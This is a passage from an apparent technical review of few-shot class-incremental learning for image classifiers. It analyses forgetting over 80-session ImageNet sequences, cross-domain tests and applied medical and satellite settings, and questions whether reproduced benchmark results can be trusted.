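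Without re-randomising, accuracy fell almost to the 1.5% expected from guessing among 65 classes, even though the session trained only about 2% of the weights. Kim, Han and colleagues had found in *Warping the Space* (2023) that accuracy on old classes deteriorates quickly even when fine-tuning updates only a small fraction of the weights, because what the network has learned is spread over most of them. But this does not explain why training about 2% of the weights did more harm than training all of them.

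Replacing the prototype classifier with an ordinary one lowered final accuracy to 48.85% but did not cause a sudden collapse. The share of weights left for later sessions mattered less. In a separate comparison, final accuracy was 57.84% when the base session got 85% of the weights and 57.44% when it got 99%, which left about 0.13% for each few-shot session. On CIFAR-100, most of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from good base features and prototypes, and little from updating the backbone.

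### Eighty sessions on ImageNet

The long test uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The base session covers 600 of them, and 80 later sessions add the other 400, each with five new classes and five training images per class (5-way 5-shot). Selective backpropagation reserves 10% of a ResNet18's roughly 11.7 million weights for these 80 sessions, so each session can train only about 15,000 weights.

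Its strongest rival early in the sequence is WaRP, proposed by Kim, Han and colleagues. WaRP expresses the weights in new coordinates so that a few of them account for most of the weights' effect on the old classes' scores. Suppose those scores depend only on the sum of two weights, $w_1+w_2$. Changing either weight alone alters the scores. If the network instead stores the sum and the difference, it can freeze the sum and train the difference without affecting the old classes. WaRP looks for such coordinates across the network, freezes the important ones and fine-tunes the rest. In a real network, the remaining coordinates probably still affect the old classes slightly, so small losses can build up.

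A useful comparison is the Lazy model that Tang and colleagues proposed, which keeps its base accuracy and learns nothing new. If a network starts at $A_0$, its Lazy version has a session accuracy of

$$\frac{600}{600+5t}\,A_0$$

after $t$ few-shot sessions. A method that scores below this line must have lost accuracy on the base classes.

| Few-shot sessions | WaRP | Lazy version of WaRP | Selective backpropagation | Its Lazy version |
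|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.20% | 63.2% | 72.45% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 58.60% | 58.3% | 61.85% | 66.9% |
| 20 | 54.90% | 54.2% | 54.26% | 62.1% |
| 30 | 51.40% | 50.6% | 50.96% | 58.0% |
| 40 | 47.80% | 47.4% | 47.93% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 42.10% | 44.6% | 45.19% | 51.1% |
| 60 | 33.30% | 42.1% | 43.01% | 48.3% |
| 70 | 20.00% | 39.9% | 40.83% | 45.8% |
| 80 | 12.90% | 37.9% | 39.08% | 43.5% |

For 40 sessions, WaRP's accuracy stayed within one point of its Lazy version's. During that time, it may have kept its base accuracy and learned almost nothing, or gains on new classes may have offset losses on old ones. Its accuracy then collapsed, and its final base accuracy was at most 21.5%, a loss of at least 41.7 points. Accumulated changes to the weights are a better explanation for the collapse than competition from new classes, which is an unlikely cause because the number of classes rose at the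 same steady rate throughout.

Selective backpropagation finished far ahead of WaRP but 4.4 points below its own Lazy version. It must have lost at least 7.3 points on the base classes, and it cannot have learned much about the new ones. If base accuracy ended at 60%, for example, accuracy on the 400 new classes was only 7.7%. A version with a vision transformer fell from 73.56% to 45.07%, just above its Lazy score of 44.1%.

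A long sequence can cause problems even with a frozen backbone. The accuracy of ADBS, which adjusts the boundaries between classes, fell from 61.50% to 14.50%, and its accuracy on base classes fell by at least 37 points. Khan and colleagues list its backbone as frozen after the base session, so the classifier must have assigned many base images to other classes. OrCo, which arranges class directions to be nearly perpendicular, fell only from 27.00% to 18.40%. Its low starting accuracy suggests that base training failed, so its stability is weak evidence of good retention.

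### Why eight sessions can miss the damage

An eight-session test of WaRP on the same classes would have ended while WaRP was still indistinguishable from its Lazy version. Damage can start slowly because, near a minimum, the base loss rises with the square of the distance the weights have moved. Suppose one session raises the base loss by 0.001. If every session pushes the weights equally far in the same direction, eight sessions raise the loss by 0.064 and 80 raise it by 6.4. If the directions are unrelated, the increases are only 0.008 and 0.08.

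Accuracy also does not reflect damage until an image's predicted class changes. Suppose the correct class leads by two points in the network's scores, and each session reduces that lead by 0.04. The prediction stays correct for 49 sessions while the lead shrinks. If many images have similar leads, their predictions will change at about the same time.

The same delay appears on a smaller scale in *Tripartite Weight-Space Ensemble for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*. With unprotected fine-tuning on miniImageNet, accuracy fell from 84.13% to 80.55% after one few-shot session, which was above the 77.7% of a Lazy version. A benchmark with only that session would have shown no clear harm. Accuracy then fell to 60.93% after three sessions and 16.73% after eight.

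A lower learning rate might have postponed WaRP's collapse, since a rate that suits eight sessions may be too high for 80. The test also has no version with hundreds of images per new class, so it cannot show that having few images caused the collapse.

Researchers also study long sequences outside the few-shot setting. *CLARE* (2026) divides ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, into 50 sessions of four classes each, and OmniBenchmark-1k into 100 sessions of ten. These tests use different data and methods from the 80-session test, so comparing the scores would not isolate the effect of having five images. In few-shot learning, *Constrained Few Shot Class Incremental Learning* (Hersche, 2022) had already reported scaling C-FSCIL to the largest problem tried until then, and its datasets included the handwritten characters of Omniglot.

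### New classes from another dataset

Ma'sum and colleagues define cross-domain FSCIL as FSCIL where the images in the base session and the few-shot sessions come from different distributions. In the main cross-domain test by Khan and colleagues, a ResNet18 learns 60 classes from miniImageNet, and then ten 20-way 5-shot sessions add all 200 bird species in CUB-200. The methods compared include Comp, which describes classes through reusable visual parts, and SoftNet, which updates only part of the backbone.

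The last column below shows what each method's accuracy on the birds would be if its base accuracy had not changed. Khan and colleagues average accuracy over classes, so the 60 base classes get 23% of the weight in this calculation.

| Method | Backbone in later sessions | Start to end | Bird accuracy if base accuracy held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrCo | frozen | 58.05% to 22.07% | 11.3% |
| FACT | frozen | 79.20% to 22.57% | 5.6% |
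| NC-FSCIL | frozen | 64.35% to 23.81% | 11.6% |
| SoftNet | updated | 67.63% to 31.08% | 20.1% |
| Comp | frozen | 59.97% to 31.19% | 22.6% |
| ALICE | frozen | 65.56% to 31.88% | 21.8% |
| WaRP | updated | 69.41% to 36.12% | 26.1% |
| Selective backpropagation | updated | 77.33% to 38.57% | 26.9% |

The steep falls are therefore compatible with either no forgetting or severe forgetting. FACT could have lost all its base accuracy and reached 29.3% on the birds. Although the totals cannot show which happened, a failure to learn seems more likely for FACT, because its features cannot change and a photograph of a bus is unlikely to end up nearest to a sparrow's prototype.

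How accuracy is averaged matters here because CUB-200 has only about 29 test images per species, compared with 100 per class in miniImageNet. If every image counted equally, base classes would make up about half the final test, and FACT's 22.57% would mean it lost at least 35 points of accuracy on the base classes.

Khan and colleagues conclude that frozen features cannot adapt to a new kind of image. The results partly support this, since the two best methods are among the three that update the backbone. Adaptation probably also matters more after a change of source. On ordinary miniImageNet, where the new classes come from the same source as the base classes, updating the backbone in the *Tripartite* method raised final accuracy only from 58.88% to 60.13%. However, the comparison lacks a version of selective backpropagation that stops training after the base session, so the method's lead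 could come from better base features or a better classifier.

Birds are also hard to tell apart, whatever the network learned first. A fair test of the change of source would train one network on other birds and another on miniImageNet, with equal numbers of base images and classes, and then train both on the same bird sessions. If the miniImageNet network lost more base accuracy, that would link the change of source to forgetting. Lower accuracy on the new birds alone would show only that its features transferred badly.

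In theory, taking new classes from a different source could even protect the old ones. If birds activate different features from buses and furniture, learning the birds should do less harm to those classes. But a backbone trained on very different images may give all the birds similar features, which would make them hard to tell apart.

A second test replaces the birds with 100 classes from Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of varied objects. Accuracy fell from 77.33% to 58.77% for selective backpropagation, from 69.41% to 54.39% for WaRP, and from 76.50% to 53.00% for ALICE, which has a frozen backbone. Freezing the backbone was evidently not a severe handicap here. ADBS fell much further, from 82.10% to 26.60%. Base classes count for 37.5% of the final accuracy, so even if ADBS misclassified every image from the new classes, its accuracy on the base classes must have fallen by at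 least 11 points.

*Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* keeps the same dataset but gives each session a different image corruption, such as blur, frost or noise. In one comparison, the accuracy of a method that adapts to unlabelled test images fell from 76.55% to 18.06% over eight sessions. But it also rose along the way, from 38.79% after the second session to 43.21% after the third, and from 23.62% to 30.87% after the fifth. Steadily accumulating forgetting would not produce those rises. If the test images have the same corruption as the session, some of the change in accuracy probably reflects how difficult each corruption makes classification.

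### How far to trust the comparison

Khan and colleagues state that they reproduced every rival method themselves with the same kind of backbone. They also corrected errors such as using test images to make training decisions. These are real advantages over copying scores from papers with different training methods. But several results are much lower than the published ones, as these figures for miniImageNet show:

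| Method | Published, start to end | Khan and colleagues, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| FACT | 72.56% to 50.49% | 70.45% to 45.46% |
| WaRP | 72.99% to 50.65% | 68.63% to 46.89% |
| SoftNet | 76.63% to 50.48% | 68.22% to 44.98% |
| OrCo | 83.30% to 58.08% | 82.30% to 54.96% |
| NC-FSCIL | 84.02% to 58.31% | 76.45% to 47.90% |

Either stricter testing or poor training could lower the scores. ALICE's accuracies match the published ones to two decimal places in all nine sessions on both miniImageNet and CIFAR-100. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so these rows were probably copied.

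The re-run clearly did not reproduce the method of Wang, Ji and colleagues on miniImageNet. The method reached only 38.27% in the base session, compared with 81.00% in the CIFAR-100 re-run. The original paper reports training ResNet18 for 500 epochs and a fall from 79.87% to 65.69% on CUB-200. The miniImageNet training may have been cut short, since it took 91 minutes, compared with 296 on CIFAR-100, while every other method took longer on miniImageNet, which has larger images.

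ALICE's reported accuracies have other irregularities. In the cross-domain tests, it started at 65.56% before the bird sessions but 76.50% before the Caltech-101 sessions, though the base session had 60 miniImageNet classes both times. Another 10.9 points of base accuracy would raise its final score on the bird test by at most 2.5 points. On the ordinary CUB-200 benchmark, its session accuracy jumped from 48.47% to 65.97% after ten new classes were added. Those classes made up only about 5% of the test, so classifying all their images correctly could not explain the rise.

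Even in these results, selective backpropagation did not lead on every dataset. Its final accuracy on miniImageNet was 54.10%, lower than that of ALICE, OrCo and ADBS, and 4.2 points below the published result for NC-FSCIL. It led on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200. On CUB-200, its accuracy fell from 82.25% to 62.51%, which was still 3.4 points higher than the next method's final accuracy.

These problems cast more doubt on the rankings than on the finding that damage can appear late. WaRP ran normally for 40 sessions before it collapsed, so a poor start cannot explain the collapse, though an unsuitable learning rate still could. Repeating the test with several learning rates, and measuring accuracy on the base classes separately, would show whether the collapse is typical.

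### Medical images, satellite images and aircraft

Applied studies use a wider range of data than the benchmarks do. Ma'sum and colleagues list 18 such studies, nine of them on medical or remote-sensing data. The data in those nine include photographs and scans, medical time series, and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. Most of the 18 keep the standard arrangement of plentiful base data followed by few-shot sessions. Only one uses the cross-domain version, and one starts from a pre-trained network.

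*Divide and Conquer* adds a test on photographs of aircraft, with 60 base classes and eight 5-way 5-shot sessions. The accuracy of its own method fell from 82.55% to 54.37%, close to the results for NC-FSCIL (81.70% to 53.23%) and C-FSCIL (82.55% to 52.76%). EEIL, designed for ample data, fell from 70.32% to 25.45% and must have lost at least 27.9 points on the base classes. The methods rank in a similar order on CIFAR-100, so EEIL's weakness is not limited to small photographs of everyday objects. However, the new classes come from the same collection as the base classes, so the test does not cover a change of camera or location.

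Another problem with medical data is that the base session may be unbalanced. Ma'sum and colleagues note that healthy cases usually far outnumber cases of a particular disease, whereas FSCIL benchmarks assume balanced base classes. A rare disease could therefore have a poorly estimated prototype from the beginning. A hospital would need to measure accuracy on that disease before and after each update, because a high average over all base classes could hide that the network had forgotten the disease or never learned it.
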